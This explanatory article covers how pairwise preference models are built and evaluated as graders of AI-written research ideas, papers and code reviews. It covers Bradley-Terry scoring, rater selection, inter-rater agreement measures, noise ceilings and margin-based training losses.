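# Pairwise preference models as graders of AI-written research and code reviews

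## What a pairwise preference model is and what it is asked to grade

A pairwise preference model is a machine-learning system that predicts which of two pieces of work a person would prefer. To build one, developers show people pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and record which one each person picks. They then train a neural network on these choices. The finished model reads one piece of work at a time and gives it a numerical score. It predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring of any two pieces more often.

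Most people have encountered this technique in chatbots, probably without knowing it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the chatbot's responses and the developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers have since applied the technique to work that takes expertise to judge, including ideas for scientific studies, research reports, full papers, peer reviews of papers, and review comments on computer code. Choosing between two proofs takes special knowledge, unlike choosing between two recipes, and even someone with that knowledge may choose the wrong one. It is much less clear how far anyone can rely on a score based on such choices.

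### From choices to scores

Most preference models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 under which the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a preference model gives one summary of a clinical trial a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. The formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a reader prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the difference, so the prediction stays the same.

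Because every item gets a score on the same scale, the rule also predicts the results of comparisons nobody has made. If a third summary scores −0.4, the first should beat it 83% of the time. These predictions make the model useful on new work, but they assume that people's preferences fit on a single scale, which is sometimes false. The model cannot represent a cycle, in which readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also cannot represent two groups of readers who want different things from a summary, because it gives each summary only one score, which is a compromise between the groups' preferences.

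Training adjusts the network until its predicted percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. This doesn't give the scale a natural zero, so you can't tell from a score of 1.2 alone whether the summary is good.

### Other kinds of grader

Preference models are one kind of grader, meaning any system, human or automatic, that scores or ranks work. An LLM judge is a general language model that scores or compares work according to written instructions, with no training on human choices. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score one piece of work on its own. An executable test runs a program or checks a machine-checkable proof, and returns a pass or a fail. The term "reward model" can overlap with these categories because it refers to how a grader is used. A reward model is a learned grader whose score developers use to train another model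 or to select among its outputs, and preference models are the most common kind.

A single study can use several kinds of grader. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written research ideas under a rubric, gave the same rubric to several LLM judges, and then trained their own preference model on the scientists' ratings. All three kinds of grader worked on the same ideas, but a good or bad result for one is not evidence about the others.

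### The work, and why no test settles its quality

The ideas in that study are about as hard to test automatically as scientific work gets. Bao and colleagues took recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the question each one addressed, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. They then sent each paper's authors five of the hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt the idea. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. To turn the ratings into comparisons, the researchers paired only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so that differences in how harshly scientists rate would not affect the results.

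Only doing the study can show whether such a hypothesis holds, and even that would not settle whether it was worth proposing. Most automatic measures of novelty compare an idea's wording or meaning with its source text, but unfamiliar wording is a poor sign of an original thought. Bao and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot show whether AI is speeding up discovery until they have been validated against the judgement of working scientists.

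A research report or a full paper offers more to check. A program can confirm that a cited article exists, or rerun an analysis if the data are available, but it cannot as easily detect that a report on a drug leaves out the one trial that matters. Peer reviews are hard to check for the same reason. A reviewer's complaint may be correct but trivial, or it may describe a serious flaw that the paper does not have, and judging which requires knowing the subject about as well as the reviewer should.

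Even in mathematics, a computer can verify a proof that differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and if a Lean proof runs without errors, its logic is sound. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version that passed this check. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean version does not correspond to what the paper says, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch may well be harmless, since Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

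Mathematicians also want more from a paper than correct logic. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred more AI-written manuscripts, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Had it reached him as a journal editor, he said, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lean checks neither relevance nor readability. Where no Lean version exists, people also have to judge whether the argument is correct. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions*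 (2026), about a set of ten research-level problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

Code is easier to test than prose. When a programmer proposes a change, many projects automatically run checks on it. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists a search for leftover to-do notes, a tidying of the layout, and tests that the new code works and doesn't break anything that worked before. These checks grade the change, but they can't grade a code review, because a review is a set of comments in ordinary language, which can't be run.

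OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, which are lists of the problems in a piece of code. One program it examined was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir", and checked only that the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. For example, "/safedir2" begins with the same characters. A test suite would expose this flaw only if its author had already thought of such a folder, in which case the review would have been unnecessary. To find out whether this comment is more useful to programmers than another comment on the same code, the obvious method is to ask them.

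Human comparison is thus the fallback for all of this work. But OpenAI noted in the same publication that as models improve, their mistakes become subtler and the people comparing outputs miss more of them. Some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with an AI assistant to evaluate the answer correctly. A preference model learns from these people's choices, including the mistaken ones.

### How much there is to read

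Automatic graders are needed because experts cannot read everything, as was clear by autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased internal model had produced the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error in one undermined the other two, and it revised fourteen more. The repository gave Lean versions for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which leaves more than half for people to check by reading.

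The release was unusual because one company published everything at once. arXiv, the largest repository of scientific preprints, is under steadier pressure. The Insider reports that it received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024. Those counts include papers by people who never used AI, so they overstate the AI-written share, perhaps by a lot. But arXiv says AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods on arXiv papers and found a substantial rise in machine-written text. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv's moderators are struggling to keep up.

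Software has moved faster still. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, programmers propose changes through pull requests, which wait for someone to accept them. According to GitHub's figures, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. The September share came to 110 million pull requests, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report. Use of AI-assisted code review on the site grew by more than 90% over the year. Much AI-written code therefore now gets an AI-written review, and someone needs to check whether those reviews are good.

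### Three uses of a score

How good a grader has to be depends on how its scores are used. The least demanding use is ranking. In best-of-n selection, for example, a developer has a model write eight reviews of the same piece of code, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. OpenAI did something similar with CriticGPT, using a reward model for critiques to guide a search that produced longer and more comprehensive critiques. It could tune the search to find more bugs, but the critiques then also reported more imaginary ones. For ranking, the grader only has to put candidates for the same task in roughly the right order. If it scores all eight reviews two points too high, their order doesn't change. If it picks the wrong review, the developer loses only the difference in quality between that review and the best of the eight.

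Using the score as a reward in training places greater demands on the grader. The model writes outputs, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely, in repeated cycles. CriticGPT was also trained this way. Because training changes what the model writes, the grader has to be right about kinds of output that the model wasn't yet producing when people made the original comparisons. Small faults also build up. Suppose a grader slightly favours long reviews. When it ranks eight reviews, it will sometimes promote the wrong one. In training, every cycle rewards length, so the reviews may keep growing long after the extra words have stopped helping.

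The most demanding use is deciding whether to accept or reject work. A journal editor, preprint moderator or software maintainer often has only one submission and nothing to rank it against. When there are several candidates, ranking always produces a winner, even if every review has missed the bug, whereas an acceptance decision must allow for rejecting them all. That requires a pass mark, a fixed score above which work counts as good enough, and the mark must represent the same quality in a topology paper and a cancer study, and from one month to the next. Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee this because only the differences between them are meaningful, so the pass mark has to be based on other evidence.

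arXiv shows what an institution can do in the meantime. Since 1 October 2026 it has allowed each author two submissions a calendar month, in every field, as a temporary measure. The Insider notes that rejected manuscripts count toward the limit too, since a moderator has to spend time on each of them before rejecting it.

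## Choosing the raters and measuring how far they agree

A preference model learns the preferences of particular people, so its developers must first choose whom to ask. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, are the cheapest. Contractors cost more, but a developer can train them and require a degree or relevant work experience. Practising scientists and programmers understand the work better, but few have time to judge thousands of pairs. For ideas that build on a published study, the study's authors know the subject best, but they may favour their own view of it.

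### Instructions, time and format

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers that Nvidia gathered from more than 6,400 contractors. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people compared each pair. Each person chose one of six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model, because Nvidia wanted human judgements.

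Nvidia told the code raters to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed established style. A grader trained on their choices will therefore favour well-commented code partly because Nvidia asked for it, whether or not programmers would have preferred it on their own. The information raters receive also matters. In OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, raters agreed more often when the company showed them a known bug in the code.

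Developers can also show raters two items at once, or ask them to score items singly and convert the scores into comparisons later. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats on judgements of visual appeal. The correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when raters compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items singly. The single scores also reflected personal habits. One rater gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Comparing only scores from the same person, as Bao and colleagues did, corrects for some raters being harsher than others, but it can't recover a rater's preference between two items they scored equally.

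### Authors as raters

Bao and colleagues chose authors as raters because they expected authors to be the best-informed and most motivated judges of ideas that extend their own work. Of the 112,101 scientists they invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Each scientist first checked an AI-written summary of their paper's question and background, along with a list of the paper's own hypotheses. They then rated five AI-written hypotheses, in random order, from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. After seeing all five, they said how likely they would be to study each one. Bao and colleagues told them in the survey that AI had written the hypotheses and that some might be weak on purpose.

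Bao and colleagues excluded scientists who had largely forgotten their paper. Every rater also had to pass three practice questions, one of which asked whether it is more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve older adults' memory. Questions this easy screen out people who aren't reading, but they don't test scientific judgement. The researchers also discarded submissions that gave the same rating throughout and took under two minutes, compared with an average of 15. They report excluding 22.1% of responses, which matches the participant counts, since 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

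A fifteen-minute survey leaves raters less than three minutes per hypothesis. That may be enough time to judge a few sentences about a subject they have studied for years, but it would not be enough for a full paper or a long proof.

Only 6% of the scientists invited responded, so the respondents might be unusual. Bao and colleagues compared them with those who did not respond and found no clear differences in career length, publications, citations or past use of AI. Reweighting the answers to match everyone invited barely changed the results. But neither check can detect a difference in attitudes to AI, and those attitudes were strong. Some scientists replied to the invitation with inappropriate messages, while others sent praise and asked to collaborate.

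The ratings show a clear bias, as scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with a similarity score that is close to 1 for two texts with the same meaning. An increase of 0.1 in that score went with ratings about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Among ideas that a scientist had rated equally on all three qualities, willingness to study the more similar idea was still about 0.13 points higher. Showing scientists their own hypotheses just before the AI's may have strengthened the bias.

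Some of this may be knowledge rather than bias. An author who has tested a hypothesis has good reason to think a similar one is probable, and an idea close to the author's own is less new to that author. It can also be sensible for authors to be more willing to pursue a familiar idea when they already have the equipment and skills. But that willingness is a poor guide for a grader meant to serve a whole field, because it reflects how well an idea suits one laboratory.

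There is good evidence that authors know things reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Just after the submission deadline, 1,342 authors ranked their own papers by quality, covering 2,592 papers. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the papers that authors had ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they had ranked last. Among accepted papers, the authors' top choices averaged 27 citations and their bottom choices 14. When the researchers split the same authors' accepted papers by final review score instead, the averages were 26 and 18, a gap that could have arisen by chance.

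Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and authors may promote the papers they like best. Su and colleagues still found the pattern after allowing for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared as a preprint. Authors' rankings can also help correct reviewers' scores. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjusted the scores to fit the authors' order and got better estimates of the score an average reviewer would give.

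These results don't remove the worry about Bao's survey. An author who ranks two of their own papers has written both, so a fondness for their own ideas affects both. In Bao's survey, the five hypotheses differed in how closely they resembled the author's work, so that fondness could decide a comparison. Comparing only hypotheses that resemble the author's work to a similar degree would remove much of the bias and still use the author's knowledge, but it would discard many pairs.

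Relying on authors also meant that the survey could not measure how often two experts would make the same choice. Each author received a custom set of hypotheses, and few papers had more than one corresponding author, so there was usually no second rating to compare. Bao and colleagues therefore had to take a figure for human agreement from elsewhere.

### One overall question or several

An overall question ("which is better?") is quick and lets raters consider whatever matters to them, but it doesn't show why they chose as they did. Bao and colleagues also asked about separate qualities, so they could see which ones most influenced the overall answer. One extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A grader trained only on the overall answers would therefore learn to favour safe ideas over surprising ones, and its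 developers might not notice.

Answers to the overall question also reflected attitudes that had little to do with quality. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to adopt the AI's ideas, even though both groups rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability similarly.

Asking raters separate questions leaves the problem of how to combine the answers. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and then give an overall rating. The contribution score was the best predictor of the overall rating, but reviewers differed in how they weighted the three scores. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of outcomes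 would change if all reviewers combined their criteria in the same way. Collecting both criterion scores and an overall rating lets a developer separate raters' opinions of the work from their priorities, and the extra question takes little time once a rater has read the material.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If they choose the same report in 8 of 10 pairs, it is 80%. The figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who chose between reports by tossing coins would agree half the time. When nearly all answers are the same, chance agreement is much higher.

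Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two people rate the same items. Suppose two programmers label 100 code-review comments as useful or not useful. They both label 85 useful and 5 not useful, and they split on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those useful. Their raw agreement is 90%. But each calls 90% of the comments useful, so by luck alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most that was possible:

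kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements, such as one rater choosing "much better" and another "much worse", more heavily than small ones.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters, even when some answers are missing. Suppose three programmers label four comments. All three call comment A useful, and two of the three call comment B useful. Only two programmers label C, and both call it not useful. Two label D, and they disagree. The share of mismatched pairs of labels is 0 for A and C, two-thirds for B and 1 for D. Weighting each comment by its number of labels gives an average of 0.40. The ten labels include six "useful" and four "not useful", so two drawn at random would differ 53% of the time. Alpha is 1 −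 0.40/0.53, or 0.25.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the papers rather than between the people who scored them. Suppose two reviewers give three papers scores of 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 7 and 9. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer is 0.6 because the second reviewer always scores two points higher. But both put the papers in the same order, so their agreement on which of any two papers is better is 100%. The intraclass correlation is more relevant when an editor compares scores from different reviewers, and agreement on order is more relevant when the same people compare every pair.

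All four measures depend on which ratings go into them. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five people rate a pair −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and discards both ratings that favoured the first answer. This may be a reasonable way to clean training data, but it makes the high weighted kappas they report, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, useless as estimates of how often specialists agree. It may also explain why general questions, where the requirements for raters were lower, scored just as high at 0.896.

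### How far peer reviewers agree

Peer review provides better evidence, because conferences routinely ask several people to judge the same paper. To set a human standard for their grader, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. They took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether two different sets of reviewers scored the same paper higher. The two sets agreed 61.0% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22.

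The 61.0% figure probably understates how often two people would agree if each had read both papers. The two papers in a comparison usually had different reviewers, so each "preference" combined two people's scores. If a generous reviewer gives the weaker paper a 6 and a harsh one gives the stronger paper a 5, the weaker paper wins. Bao and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a minimum for a reliable grader to beat. It also comes from whole papers, mostly in computer science, so it provides little direct evidence about short hypotheses in biology or medicine.

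A separate study of ICLR, Huang and Zhou's (2026) *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found almost the same level of agreement in the scores of 8,655 papers submitted to the 2025 conference. The intraclass correlation was 0.327 for one reviewer, so differences between papers accounted for about a third of the variation in individual scores. The correlation rose to 0.663 for the average of about four reviewers, the usual number per paper.

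The two studies' results are consistent. If paper quality and reviewer error are both normally distributed, two reviewers will prefer the same paper in a pair with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the intraclass correlation. With r = 0.327, this probability is 60.6%, almost exactly Bao's figure. The match isn't surprising, since Bao's data include ICLR, but it suggests that neither number is an artifact of the method.

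Agreement also depends on how much the papers differ in quality, because it is easier to tell an excellent paper from a terrible one than to separate two decent ones. In best-of-n selection, the outputs come from one model on one task and will often be close in quality, so people judging them may agree less than conference reviewers do.

### The noise ceiling

When raters disagree with each other, no grader can agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that a perfect grader could show against such labels. Suppose that one item in each pair is truly better, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

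agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.61 gives p = 0.73. A perfect grader always picks the better item, so it matches a rater whenever that rater is right, which is 73% of the time. The other 27% count as the grader's errors, although the rater made them. Using the majority choice of three raters as the label raises the ceiling:

| Agreement between two raters | Perfect grader against one rater | Perfect grader against the majority of three |
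|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 61% | 73% | 83% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

The same grader can thus score 73% in one study and 83% in another, with no difference in its ability. Anyone comparing published accuracies needs to know how many raters contributed to each label.

The 73% ceiling is the highest estimate because it is calculated as if all pairs were equally hard. At the other extreme, suppose that 22% of pairs are so obvious that every rater gets them right, and the rest are so close that raters in effect choose at random. Two raters would still agree 61% of the time, but a perfect grader would also match one rater only 61% of the time, because nobody can predict a random choice. Real pairs lie somewhere between these extremes. Under the bell-curve assumption that linked the two studies of peer review, the ceiling is about 69%.

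The grader that Bao and colleagues trained reached 62% to 69% in biology and social science, which is near this range. But the ceiling was measured with different people judging different material, so it is only a rough guide to what to expect and doesn't show that the grader has little left to learn about the ideas in the survey.

Huang and Zhou calculate a similar limit for correlations. Even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only 0.815 with ICLR's average scores. The limit rose to 0.951 on a sample of 232 papers they chose to spread evenly across most of the scale. A grader tested on such a sample will look better than it would on the papers a conference receives.

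Some studies estimate a ceiling on accuracy directly from a panel's votes. *TASTE* (2026) describes designers' choices between AI-made graphic designs, with five raters per pair. On average, 74.1% of the panel sided with its majority, and the researchers treat this as the accuracy of a typical rater. But their formula counts each rater's own vote as part of the majority that the rater is supposed to predict. Five people choosing at random would average 69%, so 74.1% is only about five points above chance. Comparing each rater with the other four would be a fairer test. The researchers' second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes perfect accuracy on clear-cut pairs and random guessing on close ones. They warn that accuracy above 78% on their data probably means that test answers leaked into training or that the labels are wrong.

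### When raters share a bias

The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two scientists compare research reports. On 20% of the pairs, confident writing misleads both of them into choosing the worse report. On the rest, each is right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 74% of all pairs, so the formula above gives a ceiling of 85%. But each of them picks the better report only 64% of the time, so a grader that always identified the better report would score 64% against either one. A grader that was misled by confident writing on the same 20% of pairs, but right on the rest, would score 84%. A developer comparing the two scores would have reason to choose the worse grader.

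No agreement statistic can detect a mistake that raters share, because they agree just as much as they would if they were right. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree strongly while amplifying the biases they have in common. Bao's scientists shared a tendency to put probability well ahead of novelty when deciding what to study. If this is caution rather than good judgement, collecting more ratings from similar scientists will strengthen the grader's bias towards caution instead of correcting it.

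The best way to check raters is to compare their judgments with evidence from outside the panel. For code reviews, that evidence can be a bug whose location the researchers already know. For research ideas, it may have to be the result of the study, which comes months or years later.

### More raters or better raters

Averaging helps when raters' mistakes are independent, but each extra rater adds less than the last. A single ICLR reviewer has an intraclass correlation of 0.327. From that, the standard formula gives 0.49 for the average of two reviewers, 0.66 for four, 0.80 for eight and 0.89 for sixteen. Going from four reviewers to eight doubles the reviewing work for each paper but raises the correlation by less than going from one to two.

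Better raters can replace some of this effort. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.36 between pairs of reviewers at ICLR 2023. The correlation was 0.49 among reviewers who reported the highest confidence and 0.24 among those who reported a lower level. By the same formula, one highly confident reviewer is worth about three of the less confident ones, but only 10% of reviewers reported the highest confidence.

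Past reviewing is a better guide to choosing raters than reputation. At a 2023 neuroscience conference where authors reviewed each other's abstracts, Zahorodnii and colleagues found no relation between the scores people received for their own work and their accuracy as reviewers. When the researchers gave more weight to people whose earlier scores had been close to the average, the error in estimating an abstract's score fell by about a sixth, from 0.055 to 0.046. But this method defines accuracy as agreement with other reviewers, so it would give less weight to a reviewer who notices a flaw that everyone else missed.

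Adding raters without checking their accuracy can leave the developer with less accurate scores. Suppose two people's scores are typically off by 1 point and a third person's by 3, with independent errors. The plain average of all three has an expected squared error of 1.22, while the average of the two careful raters has 0.50. Weighting each person's score by the inverse of their squared error lowers the error to 0.47, so even the careless rater helps a little if the weights are right.

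It is harder to say whether experts are worth their extra cost, because recent comparisons of experts with other raters mostly use everyday language rather than scientific papers or code. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.38 to 0.41 among experts and 0.29 among non-experts. Experts were also more consistent with their own earlier answers, though they still often changed them. When people labelled the same texts again later, this self-agreement was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts.

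Pooling votes can make up for some of the gap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments as hate speech or not, and an expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's labels. Kappa averaged 0.47 between two crowd workers and was 0.73 between the expert and the crowd's majority vote. When the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed 96% of the time. The majority came close to the expert's answers because most ordinary speakers could understand the comments. Pooling doesn't help with a proof that none of the raters can follow, since they will either guess or rely on the same surface features.

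A rater's attention may matter as much as their knowledge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test on 20 texts, ten on which language models agreed most (the easy texts) and ten on which they agreed least (the hard texts). On the easy texts, subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, attentive non-experts did about as well, and crowd workers agreed much less. On the hard texts, the experts' agreement fell to 60%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the two groups disagree for different reasons. Crowd workers probably disagree on easy texts because they are careless, which screening and training can reduce, while experts more likely disagree on hard texts because the question has no clear answer.

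For scientific writing and code reviews, developers should first find raters who can all follow the work. After that, getting a second and third opinion on each pair will usually help more than finding more eminent experts. These extra opinions matter most on the pairs held out to test the grader, because developers can only estimate the noise ceiling from items that several people have judged. If Bao and colleagues had sent a few hundred of their hypotheses to a second scientist in the same field, they could have measured agreement on the ideas themselves instead of taking it from conference reviews. They could also have checked whether someone with no stake in the original paper preferred the same ideas as its author.

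## Training a grader from comparisons

To turn ratings into a grader, a developer pairs the rated items, sets some pairs aside for testing, attaches a scoring layer to a language model, and adjusts the model until its scores fit the raters' choices. These steps are much the same for research ideas, reports and code reviews. Bao and colleagues describe them for the grader they trained on scientists' ratings, and report one attempt that failed.

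### Making the pairs

Suppose a scientist rates five hypotheses for novelty, giving A an 8, B a 7, C and D a 6 each, and E a 3. These make ten pairs, and every pair except C and D has a winner. The usual training method can't learn from a tied pair, and Bao and colleagues found that dropping ties made their grader more accurate.

Several of the other nine pairs are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Bao and colleagues kept only pairs of hypotheses that were next to each other in a scientist's ranking, which in this example leaves A–B, B–C and D–E. When they also included the implied pairs, the grader got nearly 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones. This is overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something that applies to others. It probably happened because each hypothesis then appears in up to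 four pairs instead of two, which makes it easier to memorise which hypotheses usually win.

Keeping only neighbours leaves the pairs on which the scientist's preference was weakest, so her choice is more likely to be due to chance. Dropping a tie can also break the chain. In the example, the three remaining pairs don't imply that B beats E, although she rated B four points higher. The method also produces little data. The 5,259 scientists who supplied usable ratings yield at most about 19,900 neighbouring pairs for each quality, before dropping ties.

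Implied pairs cause a different problem in a test set. A grader that scores A above B and B above C must score A above C, so counting that pair adds a correct answer without testing anything new. Implied pairs are also easier because the gaps between their ratings are wider. Bao and colleagues left them out of their 5,000 test pairs too, so they measured accuracy on harder comparisons than a study that tests on every possible pair.

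The developer also has to split the data by source document. If a comparison of A with B is in the training set and a comparison of B with C is in the test set, the grader has already been trained on B. Even two different hypotheses about one paper share the same background, and a grader may learn which kinds of idea that paper's author liked. Bao and colleagues tested their grader on scientists whose ratings they had kept out of training. For code reviews, the equivalent is to keep all reviews of one proposed change, and preferably all reviews from one project, in the same set.

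### From text to a score

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, from which its last layer predicts the next word. To make a grader, developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Bao and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and gave it three outputs, for novelty, feasibility and probability.

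They also include the scientist's own hypotheses in the grader's input to represent that scientist's point of view, so the grader predicts what a particular scientist would prefer. It may do this partly by checking how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own, since scientists in the survey rated ideas similar to their own as more probable and less novel. Training a second version without these hypotheses would show how much of the grader's accuracy depends on them.

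The original Bradley-Terry method was for tournaments, in which the same players meet many times, so it didn't need a network. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a public chatbot contest with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which was enough to estimate its strength from its record. A text in a training set usually appears in only one comparison, so developers typically have N/2 comparisons for N texts. Estimating a separate score for each text would take at least on the order of N log N. A network instead computes the score from the text, so a choice between two reviews also affects the scores of similar reviews.

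Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the differences between a network's scores approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. The result assumes that the numbers representing the text contain whatever determines its quality. This assumption is plausible for tone or organisation. But if the numbers don't capture whether step 14 of a proof follows from step 13, more comparisons won't help.

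### The loss

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit a choice. This is the loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the grader assigned to the choice the person made. If the preferred review scores 0.8 higher, that probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If it scores 0.8 lower, the probability is 31% and the loss is 1.17. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

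The training program adjusts the network's weights slightly after each small batch of pairs to reduce the average loss. A pair's influence on the scores is proportional to the probability that the grader gave to the outcome the rater didn't choose. In the example, the influence is 0.69 for the pair the grader predicted incorrectly and 0.31 for the pair it predicted correctly. This corrects the grader's mistakes, but it also gives a rater's careless choice the most influence when the grader was confidently right.

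The loss also discourages exaggerated gaps. Suppose that 69% of scientists would prefer A to B. With a gap of 0.8, the average loss over their choices is 0.62. Widening the gap to 2 lowers the loss for those who chose A but raises it more for the rest, and the average becomes 0.75. The average loss is lowest when the percentage predicted from the gap matches the real one, as it does here at 0.8.

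### Adding a margin

The basic loss treats a pair rated 9 and 2 the same as a pair rated 6 and 5. To distinguish them, the developer can subtract a margin, based on the difference between the ratings, from the gap between the grader's scores before computing the loss. The grader then has to score the preferred item further ahead to reach the same loss.

| Score of preferred minus score of rejected | Loss with no margin | Loss with a margin of 0.5 |
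|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| −0.8 | 1.17 | 1.54 |

Bao and colleagues made the margin proportional to the gap between the scientist's two ratings:

loss = −log σ(score gap − λ × rating gap)

The margin weight λ controls how much the rating gap affects the loss. For hypotheses rated 6 and 3, a score gap of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37 when λ is 0, 0.47 when it is 0.1, and 2.31 when it is 1. The total loss is the sum of the separate losses for novelty, feasibility and probability.

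A margin uses information that the pairs alone leave out, but it also brings back some of the differences in how raters use the scale. A scientist who often gives 1s and 9s creates larger margins than one who stays between 4 and 6, even if their opinions are equally strong. Adding a margin evidently doesn't always help, since the best margin weight was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine.

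Margins also change what the scores mean. For the scientists who prefer A to B 69% of the time, a fixed margin of 0.5 moves the score gap with the lowest average loss from 0.8 to about 1.03, which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert to 74%. The grader can still rank A and B correctly, but its developers shouldn't convert its score gaps to percentages without checking the results against new choices.

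### Choosing a checkpoint

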